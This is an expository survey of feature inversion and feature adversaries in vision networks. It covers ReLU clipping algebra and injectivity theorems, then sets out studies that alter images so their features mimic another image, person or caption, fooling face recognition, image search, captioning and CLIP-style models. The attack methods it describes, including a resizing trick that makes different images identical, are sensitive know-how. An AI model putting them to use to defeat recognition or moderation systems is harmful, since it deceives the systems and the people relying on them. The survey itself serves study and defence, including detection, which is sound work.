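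Face recognition systems often average the features of several photographs of a person. An average of non-negative vectors has no negative entries, so clipping leaves it unchanged, but there may be no input that produces it. For example, take a layer with one input $x$ and two outputs, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The input 1 gives (1, 0) and the input −1 gives (0, 1). The average of these outputs is (0.5, 0.5), but no input makes both outputs positive. The closest the layer can get is (0.5, 0) or (0, 0.5), each at a distance of 0.5. Averaging the two inputs instead gives $x = 0$, whose output (0, 0) is at a distance of 0.71.

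### What clipping does to the loss

Split the target into its positive and negative parts, $t = t^+ - t^-$, where $t^+_i = \max(0, t_i)$ and $t^-_i = \max(0, -t_i)$. Clipping replaces $t$ with $t^+$. For any output $z$,

$$\lVert z - t \rVert^2 = \lVert (z - t^+) + t^- \rVert^2 = \lVert z - t^+ \rVert^2 + \lVert t^- \rVert^2 + 2\,(z - t^+)\cdot t^-.$$

No entry is positive in both parts, so $t^+ \cdot t^- = 0$ and

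$$\lVert z - t \rVert^2 = \lVert z - t^+ \rVert^2 + \lVert t^- \rVert^2 + 2\, z \cdot t^-.$$

The first term is the clipped loss, and leaving the target unclipped adds the other two. The second term is a constant, so it doesn't affect the search. The third is never negative when $z \ge 0$, and it penalises exactly the units that are on but should be off because their target is below zero.

If some image produces $t^+$ exactly, the first and third terms are both zero for that image, so it minimises both losses. For example, suppose two units can take any non-negative values independently, and $t = (3, -2)$. The output $(3, 0)$ minimises both losses, giving a clipped loss of 0 and an unclipped loss of 4. Dividing the unclipped loss by $\lVert t \rVert^2 = 13$ gives a normalised squared error of 0.31, which looks like a failed inversion even though no image could do better.

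Cosine similarity has a similar limit. For $z \ge 0$,

$$z \cdot t = z \cdot t^+ - z \cdot t^- \le z \cdot t^+ \le \lVert z \rVert \, \lVert t^+ \rVert,$$

and dividing by $\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert$ shows that the cosine cannot exceed $\lVert t^+ \rVert / \lVert t \rVert$. If $t$ has at least one positive entry, a non-negative vector reaches this limit by pointing in the direction of $t^+$. (If $t$ has none, no non-negative vector has a positive cosine with it.) For (3, −2) the limit is $3/\sqrt{13}$, or 0.83. For a long vector of pure Gaussian noise, about half the squared length is in the positive entries, so the limit is about 0.71. A reported cosine of 0.7 can thus be a poor match or a nearly perfect one, depending on how much of the target is negative.

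### When clipping changes the answer

The two losses can have different minimisers when $t^+$ is unreachable. With the same target (3, −2), this happens if both features equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for the same number $x$, so that the outputs are always equal. For $x \ge 0$, the unclipped loss is $(x-3)^2 + (x+2)^2$, which is smallest at $x = 0.5$. The clipped loss is $(x-3)^2 + x^2$, which is smallest at $x = 1.5$.

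By the identity above, clipping reduces the squared distance between the target and every possible layer output $z \ge 0$ by at least $\lVert t^- \rVert^2$, but this doesn't guarantee a better answer. If the two entries are noisy readings of the same quantity, with independent Gaussian errors of equal size, then minimising the unclipped distance gives the maximum-likelihood estimate. The −2 is evidence that the true value is small, and replacing it with 0 discards part of that evidence.

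Adding more units doesn't average out the error from clipping. Suppose 100 features all equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the true value is 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The average of the noisy features has a standard error of 0.1, so the estimate from unclipped features will usually be below 0.2. Clipping sets the negative errors to zero and keeps the positive ones, so the average of the clipped features is about 0.4, and adding units brings it closer to 0.4. Real features are less tightly linked, but they are often redundant, which is one reason inversion from noisy features can work.

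Noise is therefore a reason not to clip. The choice is less clear for a freely optimised target. A large negative entry may mean that the unit should be kept firmly off, or it may mean nothing because the optimisation did not account for the ReLU. If it means nothing, clipping is reasonable. Clipping is also reasonable for predicted features, unless the size of a negative prediction reflects the model's confidence that the unit is off.

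With an image prior, clipping can change the solution even when $t^+$ is reachable. The prior pulls the solution away from an exact match, and the extra penalty then affects which compromise is best. Mahendran and Vedaldi's objective divides the squared distance by $\lVert t \rVert^2$, so clipping also changes the balance between the match and the prior. For (3, −2), the divisor falls from 13 to 9, which gives the feature match 44% more weight. These effects follow from the algebra, but their size on a trained network would have to be measured.

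### Units that are switched off

ReLU can also stall the search even when the target is reachable. Suppose a unit outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ for an image with two pixels, and its target is 0.5. The image (0.75, 0.75) matches exactly. If the search starts at (0.2, 0.3), the value before the ReLU is −0.5 and the output is 0. The error is −0.5, but backpropagation multiplies it by the slope of the ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs, so both pixels get a gradient of zero and the search never moves.

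In a real layer, gradients from the active units keep changing the image, which may switch the inactive unit on, but its own error contributes nothing to this. A unit that is on but should be off does get a gradient from its own error until it switches off. Leaving a negative target unclipped strengthens this gradient. With a clipped target, the derivative with respect to an unwanted output $z_i$ is $2z_i$, which shrinks to zero as the output does. With an unclipped target it is $2z_i + 2|t_i|$, which stays above $2|t_i|$ until the unit is off.

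*Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (Yu and Gao, 2024) analyses this problem for input optimisation in general. The gradient describes the network only within the small region of inputs where the same units are on. A step may cross into another region where the network behaves quite differently. At the border between two regions, ordinary gradient descent rarely accounts for the direction that would switch a unit on, even if that direction is better.

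Restarting from different images is the simplest remedy, because different units are on at the start. In the example, a search starting at (0.7, 0.6) begins with a positive output and an ordinary gradient. Restarts don't help with a unit that is off for every permitted image, because it can never reach a positive target.

Another remedy is to match the values before the ReLU, where the slope is not zero. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* does this, since the face descriptors it imitates come from a fully connected layer before its ReLU. Someone who has only the features after the ReLU knows the earlier value exactly where a feature is positive, but where it is zero they know only that the earlier value was zero or less. With $a_i$ for the value before the ReLU, the conditions from Behrmann and colleagues suggest the loss

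$$\sum_{t_i > 0} (a_i - t_i)^2 + \sum_{t_i \le 0} \max(0, a_i)^2.$$

This loss is zero for exactly the same images as the clipped loss, but an inactive unit with a positive target now gets a gradient. In the two-pixel example, the difference $a - t$ is −1 and the gradient is −2 for each pixel. One step of size 0.25 gives (0.7, 0.8), which matches the target. For a single layer, the loss is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. In a deep network, it fixes the missing gradient only at the last ReLU, and inactive units in earlier layers still block the gradient.

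Yu and Gao instead use a smoother substitute for the gradient. They give every hidden unit a switch that can take values between off and on, pass that value through a steep S-shaped function, and optimise the switches together with the input. They penalise any switch that disagrees with the actual state of its unit. They report better results than standard gradient methods on attacks against image classifiers, image reconstruction with generative models, and choosing actions in reinforcement learning. Image reconstruction is the closest of the three to feature inversion.

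### Average pooling

ResNet-50's final feature vector has 2,048 entries, each the average of one channel over a 7 by 7 grid of positions. The averaging comes after a ReLU, so all 49 values are non-negative, and an entry is zero only if all 49 are zero. A zero in the target therefore fixes the value at every position, while a positive entry fixes only the sum. For example, a target of 0.2 requires the 49 values to add up to 9.8, which could be 0.2 at every position or 9.8 at one and zero at the rest.

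Exact zeros may also be rare in real vectors of this kind. If each position were off 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 49 would be off only 0.6% of the time. Neighbouring positions are not independent, so the true figure is probably higher, but it is still far below 90%. Clipping turns a small positive average that noise has pushed below zero into an exact zero. A clipped target may therefore contain many more zeros than any real image would produce, which would make it unreachable even though it has no negative entries.

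Pooling makes the inactive-unit problem milder because a channel's gradient disappears only if all 49 positions are inactive. Otherwise, only the active positions pass the gradient back, each with a factor of 1/49.

### Signed and normalised features

Clipping is wrong when the extractor can output negative numbers. If it outputs $(x_1, x_2)$ without a ReLU, the target (3, −2) is reachable, and clipping would replace it with (3, 0). The final features of a vision transformer usually have both signs, as do the values of any layer before its ReLU. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* takes its face descriptors from before a ReLU, so clipping the averaged descriptors it uses as targets would discard information about the person. GELU, which transformers use in place of ReLU, has a minimum of about −0.17, so targets for its outputs would be clipped at about −0.17 rather than 0.

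Many systems subtract each feature's mean $\mu_i$ and divide by its standard deviation $s_i$, which also moves the limit. A ReLU output of zero becomes $-\mu_i/s_i$, so the rescaled target should be clipped there. For a feature with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is −2. An entry of −1 corresponds to an original value of 0.2, which is possible for a ReLU output, but clipping the entry at zero would raise the original value to the mean, 0.4.

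Other systems scale the whole vector to length one. If the original features come from a ReLU, the scaled ones are still non-negative, but clipping shortens the target, so it has to be rescaled to length one afterwards. The result has the same direction as $t^+$, which has the highest cosine with the original target among non-negative vectors. An easy way to find out which case applies is to run the extractor on a few hundred photographs and record the smallest value of each feature.

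### What a ReLU layer loses

A layer is one-to-one, or *injective*, if different inputs always give different outputs. Near an input where no unit is exactly at its threshold, a ReLU layer is a linear map that uses only the active units. It therefore loses information there unless the weights of those units span the input space, which requires at least $n$ active units when the input has $n$ dimensions.

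*Signal recovery from Pooling Representations* (Bruna, Szlam and LeCun, 2013) uses this to show that a layer without biases needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs. For any input $x$ that leaves no unit exactly at zero, the units that are on for $x$ are off for $-x$, and the others are on for $-x$. Each group must contain at least $n$ units, and the groups don't overlap, so the layer has at least $2n$ outputs.

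Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* that the general criterion from Bruna and colleagues did not always agree with injectivity. They proved that a ReLU layer is injective if and only if, for every input, the weight vectors of the units that are on or exactly at zero span the input space. They also showed that a layer with exactly $2n$ outputs can meet this condition only if its units come in opposite pairs, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, where subtracting the second from the first recovers $x$.

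Layers with random weights need to be much wider, because the condition must hold even for the input that switches on the fewest units. For a given input, each random unit is on with probability one half, so $2n$ outputs would leave about $n$ on, and fewer for some inputs. Puthawala and colleagues proved that wide Gaussian layers are almost never injective with up to 3.3 outputs per input dimension and almost always are with at least 10.5. Later work conjectured a sharp threshold at 8.34. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues, 2023) treated the question as a problem in statistical physics and predicted a threshold near 6.7. *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (Xie, 2026) proved that a sharp threshold exists and is at least 4 and below 7. Numerical evaluation of Xie's formula gives about 6.698.

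These results cover every possible input, but inversion only has to handle a limited range of pixel values. If all pixels lie between 0 and 1, a layer that outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each pixel preserves all the information with only $n$ outputs. *Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) studies bounded inputs and shows that biases help there, because they can keep enough units active throughout the permitted range. On unbounded inputs, biases cannot reduce the required width below $2n$. The paper also gives reconstruction formulas, which amount to solving the linear equations of the active units.

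AlexNet's first layer has 1.88 outputs per input, so after the ReLU it cannot be injective on all inputs. For a particular photograph to have different outputs from every nearby image, at least 53% of the outputs would generally have to be on. Mahendran and Vedaldi nevertheless found that, for ordinary photographs, the first few layers are essentially an invertible code. Their smoothness penalty can fill in some of what the ReLU removes, and another input that gives the same outputs as a photograph need not look natural.

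Behrmann and colleagues measured how much information the first layer of a network lost for individual images. They trained a network with 3,500 units in that layer on handwritten digits of 784 pixels. They assumed that a test image had a single pre-image if it activated at least 784 units. Between 723 and 784 active units, some sets of pre-images were bounded and others were unbounded (ignoring the limits on pixel values). Below 723, all were unbounded. In the bounded cases, the active units determined the image so closely that any remaining change was imperceptible. A layer with only 100 units lost far more, and the researchers could alter a 3 until it looked like a 6 or a 4 without changing any of the layer's outputs.

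A unique pre-image can still be hard to recover. Suppose two inputs feed three units with weights (1, 0), (1, 0.01) and (0, 1). If $x_2$ is negative, the third unit is off, and $x_2$ can only be found by subtracting the first output from the second and multiplying by 100. An error of 0.001 in one output then becomes an error of 0.1 in $x_2$. Leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small slope instead of zero, has a similar weakness. It is injective whenever the weights alone are, but with a slope of 0.01, recovering a negative value multiplies any error by 100. Behrmann and colleagues describe such functions as exchanging invariance for an unstable inverse.

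The guarantees on stability have improved. Let $\sigma$ be the smallest singular value of the active weights over all inputs, which measures how weakly the layer responds to a change in the worst direction. Puthawala and colleagues proved that in an injective layer with $m$ outputs, two inputs at distance $d$ have outputs at least $\sigma d / \sqrt{2m}$ apart. With 5,000 outputs, that is only $0.01\,\sigma d$. *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* (Freeman and Haider, 2025) raised the guarantee to $0.5\,\sigma d$ for any number of outputs, and no guarantee can exceed $\sigma d$. So if the features match to within $\varepsilon$, the input is within $2\varepsilon/\sigma$ of the original.

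Checking whether a given layer is injective is impractical in general. Froese and colleagues proved the problem coNP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their best algorithm takes on the order of $(n+1)^n$ steps, which is too many for an image. Checking a single image is much easier and only requires computing the rank of the weights of the units that are on. If the rank equals the number of pixels, no other image gives the same output from that layer.

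## Images that carry another image's features, from 2015

The impostor images of Tatu and colleagues shared a hand-designed descriptor with a different picture. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) produced the same effect in deep networks in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, first posted in November 2015. They used the term *feature adversaries* for images that look like one picture but whose features match those of another.

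Earlier adversarial images only had to make a network output a wrong label, which is a fairly weak requirement because each label covers a large region of feature space. A feature adversary must have features close to one particular point in that space.

### A search that stays near a picture

Sabour and colleagues started from a real photograph, the source $x_s$, instead of noise. As in the formulation given earlier, they minimised the feature distance to a guide image while keeping every pixel value within $\delta$ of the source's. They used L-BFGS-B, which estimates curvature from recent gradients and keeps every variable within set bounds. For most layers and networks they set $\delta = 10$ on a scale of 0 to 255, which made the changes barely visible, and the guide could not be made out in them. Layers near the input needed a larger $\delta$.

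The objective has no smoothness penalty, so the resulting image can contain the high-frequency patterns that Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalty suppressed, as long as they are faint.

Faint patterns can have large effects because a network adds up so many pixels. For example, a unit might sum 154,587 pixel values with weights of equal size and mixed signs. If every pixel changes by 10 in the direction of its weight's sign, all the effects add up. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about $\sqrt{154{,}587} \approx 393$ times smaller. The effect of random noise is therefore a poor guide to the effect of optimised noise of the same strength.

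### How close the features came

The main experiments used the second fully connected layer (fc7, with 4,096 outputs) of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. For 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, CaffeNet never gave the altered image the source's class, and it gave the guide's class in 95% of cases, although the objective contains no labels. The altered image got the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG CNN-S, and two more AlexNets, one trained on pictures of places and the other on pictures of both places and objects.

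Sabour and colleagues also measured the distance between the altered image's features and the guide's, as a fraction of the distance between the source's features and the guide's. They repeated this on an untrained CaffeNet with random orthogonal weights.

| Layer and weights | $\delta = 5$ | $\delta = 10$ | $\delta = 15$ | $\delta = 20$ | $\delta = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2, trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
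| conv2, random | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| fc7, trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| fc7, random | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A change of at most 10 per pixel value removes 88% of the distance at fc7 but only a third at the second convolutional layer, which fits the earlier finding that shallow layers constrain the image much more tightly. At fc7, the distance falls as much in the random network as in the trained one, so the effect can't come from CaffeNet's training on photographs. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be responsible.

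On small images, such as handwritten digits, the method sometimes worked only when $\delta$ was raised until traces of the guide showed. Some of this would follow from the cancellation argument, since a 784-pixel digit gives a factor of only 28. On a CaffeNet retrained to recognise photographic styles, the search at fc7 often stopped far from the guide's features, though it worked on the final class scores.

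### Do the features look natural?

A system might still detect these images if their features were unusual, so Sabour and colleagues compared those features with the features of ordinary photographs.

The first test compared the nearest neighbours of the altered image and its guide among the training photographs of the guide's class. On CaffeNet, the two images had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% of pairs and shared at least two in 95%. On GoogLeNet, they had the same three in 87% of pairs and shared at least two in 100%.

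Two further tests asked whether the altered image fits the local arrangement of points around the guide. For one, they took 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours, fitted a flat Gaussian cloud to them, centred it on the guide, and computed how probable the altered image was under it. The other makes no assumption of flatness. With $x_1, \dots, x_k$ for the features of the 15 reference photographs, $g$ for the guide's features and $z$ for those under test, it computes

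$$\Omega(z, g) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{(x_i - z) \cdot (x_i - g)}{\lVert x_i - z \rVert \, \lVert x_i - g \rVert},$$

which is 1 if the reference points lie in the same directions from $z$ as from $g$. By both measures the altered images looked like ordinary members of the neighbourhood. Images optimised only for a wrong label did not fit the Gaussian cloud around their own nearest neighbour.

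I would not treat these as three independent findings.

The altered features usually lie much closer to the guide than its natural neighbours do, and almost any point that close would score well on all of these measures. The results still show that a detector using only fc7 features would have little evidence that an image had been altered.

### Inverting the features layer by layer

Sabour and colleagues applied Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion method to the altered images, reconstructing each from the third convolutional layer, the last pooling layer and fc7. Reconstructions from the lower layers looked more like the source, while those from the higher layers looked like the guide. The change from source to guide almost always began at the layer whose features the search had matched. When that was the third convolutional layer, the reconstruction from that layer mixed the two images.

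Altered images can mislead anyone who inverts a feature vector to find out what image produced it. The fc7 features of an altered car photograph can invert to an image of a dog, and nothing in the reconstruction would show that the input was a car. A natural-looking inversion with a good feature match is evidence about the input only if nobody has tampered with that input.

### Why a linear account falls short

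Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had explained wrong-label images by arguing that networks are too linear, so that many small effects add up as in the sum above. Sabour and colleagues tested whether this also explains feature adversaries. They replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source, $f(x_s) + J(x - x_s)$, and optimised the image against that. The resulting images stayed at least about 80% of the original distance from the guide, while the full search reached 50% or less for every layer from conv2 up, given a large enough $\delta$.

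The likely reason is that the full search switches many ReLUs on or off, which the linear approximation does not capture. At fc7, the units active for both the source and the altered image made up only 12% of those active for either. For wrong-label images, the overlap was 39%. At the third convolutional layer, the overlaps were 60% and 85%, respectively. The share of active units hardly changed in the convolutional layers, so the search turned off about as many units there as it turned on.

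### Any vector as the target

In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, each target is the average of the face descriptors from up to 50 pictures of someone, so it represents a person rather than a single photograph. Each gradient step changes pixel values by at most 1, and the search stops as soon as the system accepts the match.

The experiment used one photograph of each of 12 people and tested whether altering it could make a system identify it as each of the roughly 2,600 people in a face dataset. Every attempt succeeded when the system compared descriptors by distance, and about 98.3% succeeded when the complete network predicted the identity. The changes were also slightly less visible in the distance-based systems, as measured by SSIM after aligning the images. Distinctive faces needed larger changes than average-looking ones.

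The paper concludes that systems built on deep features are easier to attack than the complete network, but this comparison depends on the acceptance threshold. The distance-based systems accepted one in a thousand impostors even without an attack. With a stricter threshold, an attack would need a closer feature match and more visible changes to the image.

### Matching pooled statistics

Image search engines also compare feature vectors. In *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019) wanted to let people search for a private picture without uploading it. They altered an unrelated picture, such as a flower, until a search with it returned the results for the private one.

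A search engine usually pools each channel's values over all positions, and the user may not know which kind of pooling it uses. Tolias and colleagues therefore compared several choices of which features to match. Two images whose features match under one kind of pooling can still differ under another. For example, a channel with the values 0, 0, 2 and 2 at four positions has an average of 1, as does a channel with the values 1, 1, 1 and 1, but their maximums are 2 and 1. Matching the whole histogram of a channel's values also matches the average, the maximum and the result of any other pooling that ignores position. Matching every value at every position matches the result of any pooling, including pooling that depends on position, but takes much more computing time.

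On AlexNet, images matched to one kind of pooling had a cosine similarity of 1.000 to the target under that pooling but 0.909 under plain averaging. Histogram matching gave a similarity of at least 0.979 under all five kinds of pooling tested. On a benchmark of Paris landmarks, the real queries scored between 32.9 and 44.1 out of 100, depending on the pooling, and the altered queries then scored within 0.8 points of them.

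Resizing was a bigger obstacle, because it alters the fine patterns the match depends on. When ResNet-18 received the images at a size the optimisation had not covered, histogram matching dropped 20.7 points on the same benchmark. Blurring the image before each resize during the optimisation reduced the drop to 11.9 points.

Tolias and colleagues then inverted the altered images' full feature maps to see whether this revealed the private picture. It did when the maps had been matched at every position, but not when they had been matched by histogram or pooled vector. Pooled features can therefore agree almost perfectly even when the underlying maps represent different scenes.

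### Same features, same answer

Many systems pass an image's feature vector to a second model, which writes a caption or answers a question. Chaturvedi and Garain (2019), in *Mimic and Fool*, reasoned that if two images have the same features, the second model must treat them alike, so an attacker needs only the feature extractor.

Chaturvedi and Garain started from a black image and changed it to match the features of each of 1,000 photographs in turn. The resulting images looked like noise, and their structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals was almost zero. One captioning model gave the same caption as for the original in 74.0% of cases, and another did so in 81.0%. Many of the captions that didn't match differed by only a few words. A question-answering model gave the same answer as for the original in 87.1% of cases, not counting questions it answered the same way for a black image.

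In a second version, they started from a fixed photograph of food and made fewer, smaller steps. The success rate fell to 56.9% and 50.3% for captions and 72.8% for questions. The average PSNR between the altered and starting images was 23.8 to 27.6 decibels, depending on the model. Sabour and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 10, which keeps the PSNR at or above 28.1 decibels, so the changes here were larger overall.

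### A one-to-one network is not a defence

Chaturvedi and Garain tested whether these results depend on information that the extractor discards. They used i-RevNet, a network built so that no two images have the same features. It turns the 150,528 numbers of a colour image into 150,528 features, from which the image can be computed exactly.

One experiment used 100 correctly classified photographs from 41 classes and a starting image from another class. When each pixel value could change by at most 2, the network assigned the altered starting image the same class as the photograph it imitated in 86% of cases. The rate rose to 99% with a limit of 5 and 100% with a limit of 10.

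One-to-one only means that different images never have *identical* features. They can still be extremely close. Consider a network with two pixels and two outputs,

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \big(100\,(x_1 + x_2),\ 0.01\,(x_1 - x_2)\big).$$

The mapping is one-to-one, because dividing the first output by 100 and multiplying the second by 100 gives the sum and difference of the pixels, which determine both pixels. Suppose the source is (0.5, 0.5), with features (100, 0), and the guide is (0.9, 0.11), with features (101, 0.0079). Adding 0.005 to each pixel of the source changes its features to (101, 0). This reduces their distance from the guide's features from about 1 to 0.0079, although the changed source still looks nothing like the guide.

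The network amplifies image differences in one direction and shrinks them in the other, so a tiny change to the source moves its features a long way, while a large difference from the guide barely shows in the features.

The i-RevNet experiment is weaker evidence for this than the example suggests, because it judged success by whether the images got the same class, not by the distance between their features. The 1,000 class scores depend on far fewer combinations of features than there are features, so two images can share a class while many of their features differ. This insensitivity to large changes is usually called *excessive invariance*. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) studies it in invertible networks and treats feature adversaries as equivalent to one of its own attacks, which searches for different images that give nearly the same response.

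### Text as the target

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder trained together so that a picture and its caption get feature vectors pointing in similar directions. This means a target vector for feature inversion can be computed from a sentence.

Such a target is unusual because image and text features occupy different regions of the shared space, a separation known as the *modality gap*. Even a photograph and a fitting caption typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, so an artificial image could score higher than any real one. Freiberger (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, found single images that score highly for many different captions and linked them to the gap.

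Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FoCLIP*, extended this work. Their loss has one term for the average similarity to a set of captions, one that penalises uneven scores across the captions, and one that keeps pixel values in range. The first term is equivalent to matching a single target. If $\hat g$ is the image's feature vector and $\hat t_1, \dots, \hat t_N$ are those of the captions, all scaled to length one, then

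$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat g \cdot \hat t_i = \hat g \cdot \bar t, \qquad \bar t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat t_i,$$

so the average similarity cannot exceed the length of $\bar t$. The more the captions differ, the more their vectors cancel and the lower this limit. Chen and colleagues report average score increases of 42.7% for the titles and artists of ten famous artworks, and 27.3% for sets of 25 to 100 ImageNet classes. An image optimised from a picture of sunflowers reached 0.709 for the *Mona Lisa*.

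Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Unaligning Everything*, instead adjusted an image to match the features of one text at a time, without visibly changing the picture. They used ImageBind, a model that places images, text and other inputs in one feature space, and minimised the squared distance between the image's features and the text's. They report success for every text they tried, including a set of 992 short toxic comments.

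The starting image can be blank. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from a white image and had only black-box access to a similarity score. They randomly changed single colour values and kept the changes that raised the score. After 50,000 tries, they had changed fewer than 0.3% of the values for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and the image looked like a white page with a few coloured dots. OpenCLIP still ranked the chosen ImageNet class first among 1,000 in 94.1% of cases. The same number of random dots did no better than chance.

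The average cosine similarity to the class description was 0.331, compared with 0.267 for real photographs of the class. That is high enough to rank first, but far below the 1 that an exact pre-image of the text vector would have. Targets taken from individual images were substantially harder to match than text targets.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without captions, using the average features of each class's photographs as targets. DINOv3 ranked the chosen class first in 85.8% of cases, so the modality gap cannot be the whole explanation. The rate was lower for larger versions of DINOv3, falling from 96.5% for the smallest of three to 72.5% for the largest.

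### Transfer between networks

All these searches match the features of one particular network. Several of the studies then showed the images to another.

| Study | Optimised on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | One of several classifiers | The others | 54% misclassified on average, usually not as the guide's class |
| Tolias and colleagues | AlexNet and ResNet-18 together | VGG16 | Search score on Paris landmarks fell from 54.0 to 6.6 |
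| Chaturvedi and Garain | Inception-v3 | VGG16 | 15 different captions for 1,000 images, all fitting the starting picture |
| Gupta and colleagues | OpenCLIP | DINOv3 | Chosen class ranked first in 0.6% of cases |
| Gupta and colleagues | OpenCLIP, 16-pixel patches | OpenCLIP, 32-pixel patches | Chosen class ranked first in 1.1% of cases |

A second network may misclassify an altered image, but the image rarely produces the chosen features there. Even the 54% is hard to interpret, because Sabour and colleagues give no matching figure for the unaltered sources, and networks of that period misclassified many ordinary photographs. The pattern would make sense if each network has its own stretched and squeezed directions, since an image built to match features using one network's directions would have no particular reason to match them in another.

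The usual attempted remedy is to match several networks at once, though two were not enough for Tolias and colleagues. *MIRAGE* (2026) uses eight CLIP-style encoders along with self-supervised ones. It is meant to protect personal photographs by altering them so that an unknown moderation model will flag them as unsafe, which should stop an editing service from processing them.

### Detection

Small distortions often break the match. Gupta and colleagues found that mild JPEG compression or a slight crop sharply reduced their success rates on both encoders. Chen and colleagues used a similar weakness to detect optimised images. Converting their optimised images to greyscale lowered the CLIP score by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the original photographs. Their detector flags an image if its score is high in colour and drops too far in greyscale.

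The test was 91% accurate on altered images from 25 ImageNet classes and an equal number of originals. Chen and colleagues appear to have tuned the thresholds on the same images, and they caution that the test may not work for other attacks. They argue that an attacker would struggle to keep the score high in both versions, but they report no experiment with images optimised to do so. Accuracy on a balanced set also overstates how useful the test would be where altered images are rare. If it misjudged 9% of both altered and genuine images, then in a collection of 10,000 with ten altered images it would flag about nine altered images and 900 genuine ones. Robust training, the other main response, changes the network instead of screening its inputs.

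Two different images can become identical before they reach the network. Most systems first shrink the image, and Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified Interface Aliases* that this step can erase a visible difference. With a common method of halving an image's size, adding 1, −3, 3 and −1, or any multiple of that pattern, to four neighbouring columns of pixels leaves the result exactly the same. They used this to make 45 pairs of images that had different correct answers, such as one with two marks and one with three, but reached three vision-language models as identical numbers. It worked for 17 of the 20 resizing set-ups they examined, all of which shrank the image by a whole-number factor.

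No check on the shrunken image can separate such a pair, so a detector would need the full-size original. Feature adversaries are easier to detect in this respect, because their pixels still differ from the guide's when they enter the network. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that some test can distinguish any two inputs that differ at that point.

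## Learned decoders and generative priors, from 2015

Mahendran and Vedaldi's method runs a new search for each image and relies only on a smoothness penalty to favour natural-looking results. In 2015, researchers began replacing the search, the penalty or both with a network that outputs images.

### Training a second network to invert the first

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder, a network that turns feature vectors back into images. Training examples are easy to make because each photograph is the target output for its own feature vector. The decoder for AlexNet's last layer passes the 1,000 class scores through three fully connected layers, reshapes the result into 4 by 4 maps, and doubles their width and height five times to produce a 128 by 128 pixel image. Each layer of AlexNet needs its own decoder, and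 training took 15 to 60 passes through the ImageNet photographs.

Once the decoder is trained, an inversion takes one forward pass. Dosovitskiy and Brox report about 5 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with 6 seconds for the gradient search. The decoder also doesn't need the extractor's gradients, so they could invert local binary patterns, a descriptor that records only which neighbours of a pixel are brighter than it.

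They measured image error as the distance to the original divided by the average distance between two test images. From HOG descriptors, the decoder's error was 0.24, compared with 0.61 for HOGgles and 0.63 for the gradient search. This is largely unsurprising, since only the decoder was trained to minimise that error.

### Why the reconstructions are blurred

The decoder $g$ minimises the average squared pixel error over the training images. For any set of images, the single image with the smallest mean squared distance to all of them is their mean, so the best possible decoder outputs

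$$g(t) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,x \mid f(x) = t\,],$$

the average of all natural images with the target features, weighted by how common they are. Dosovitskiy and Brox call this the *expected pre-image*.

Take the network that outputs the sum of two pixels, and suppose that the only images with a sum of 1 are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which are equally common. The decoder outputs (0.5, 0.5), an image that never occurs. Its squared error is always 0.32. Picking one of the two real images at random gives an error of 0 half the time and 1.28 the other half, or 0.64 on average, which is twice as much. The factor of two is general. If $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the images compatible with a target, and $m$ is their mean, then

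$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x - m \rVert^2.$$

A method that returns a sharp and perfectly representative sample therefore scores about 3 decibels worse in PSNR than one that returns the blur.

Averaging can also produce an image that doesn't match the features. The average image (0.5, 0.5) has the right sum, but if the network output the larger of the two pixels instead of the sum, both real images would give 0.9 and their average would give 0.5.

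Details that remain after the averaging are those that the features determine fairly well, at least for images like those in the training set. For AlexNet, these included the colours and rough positions of large objects, even in reconstructions from the last layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the same depth had lost both. To test whether the decoder was just reproducing the typical colour of a class, Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a red apple to green and to blue, and the decoder recovered the new colours from the class scores. Setting the five largest scores to zero did little damage to the reconstructions, so most of the information about the image is in the small scores of the other classes.

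They also set every positive feature to the same fixed value, so the features showed only which ReLUs were active. This hardly changed the reconstructions from the first fully connected layer.

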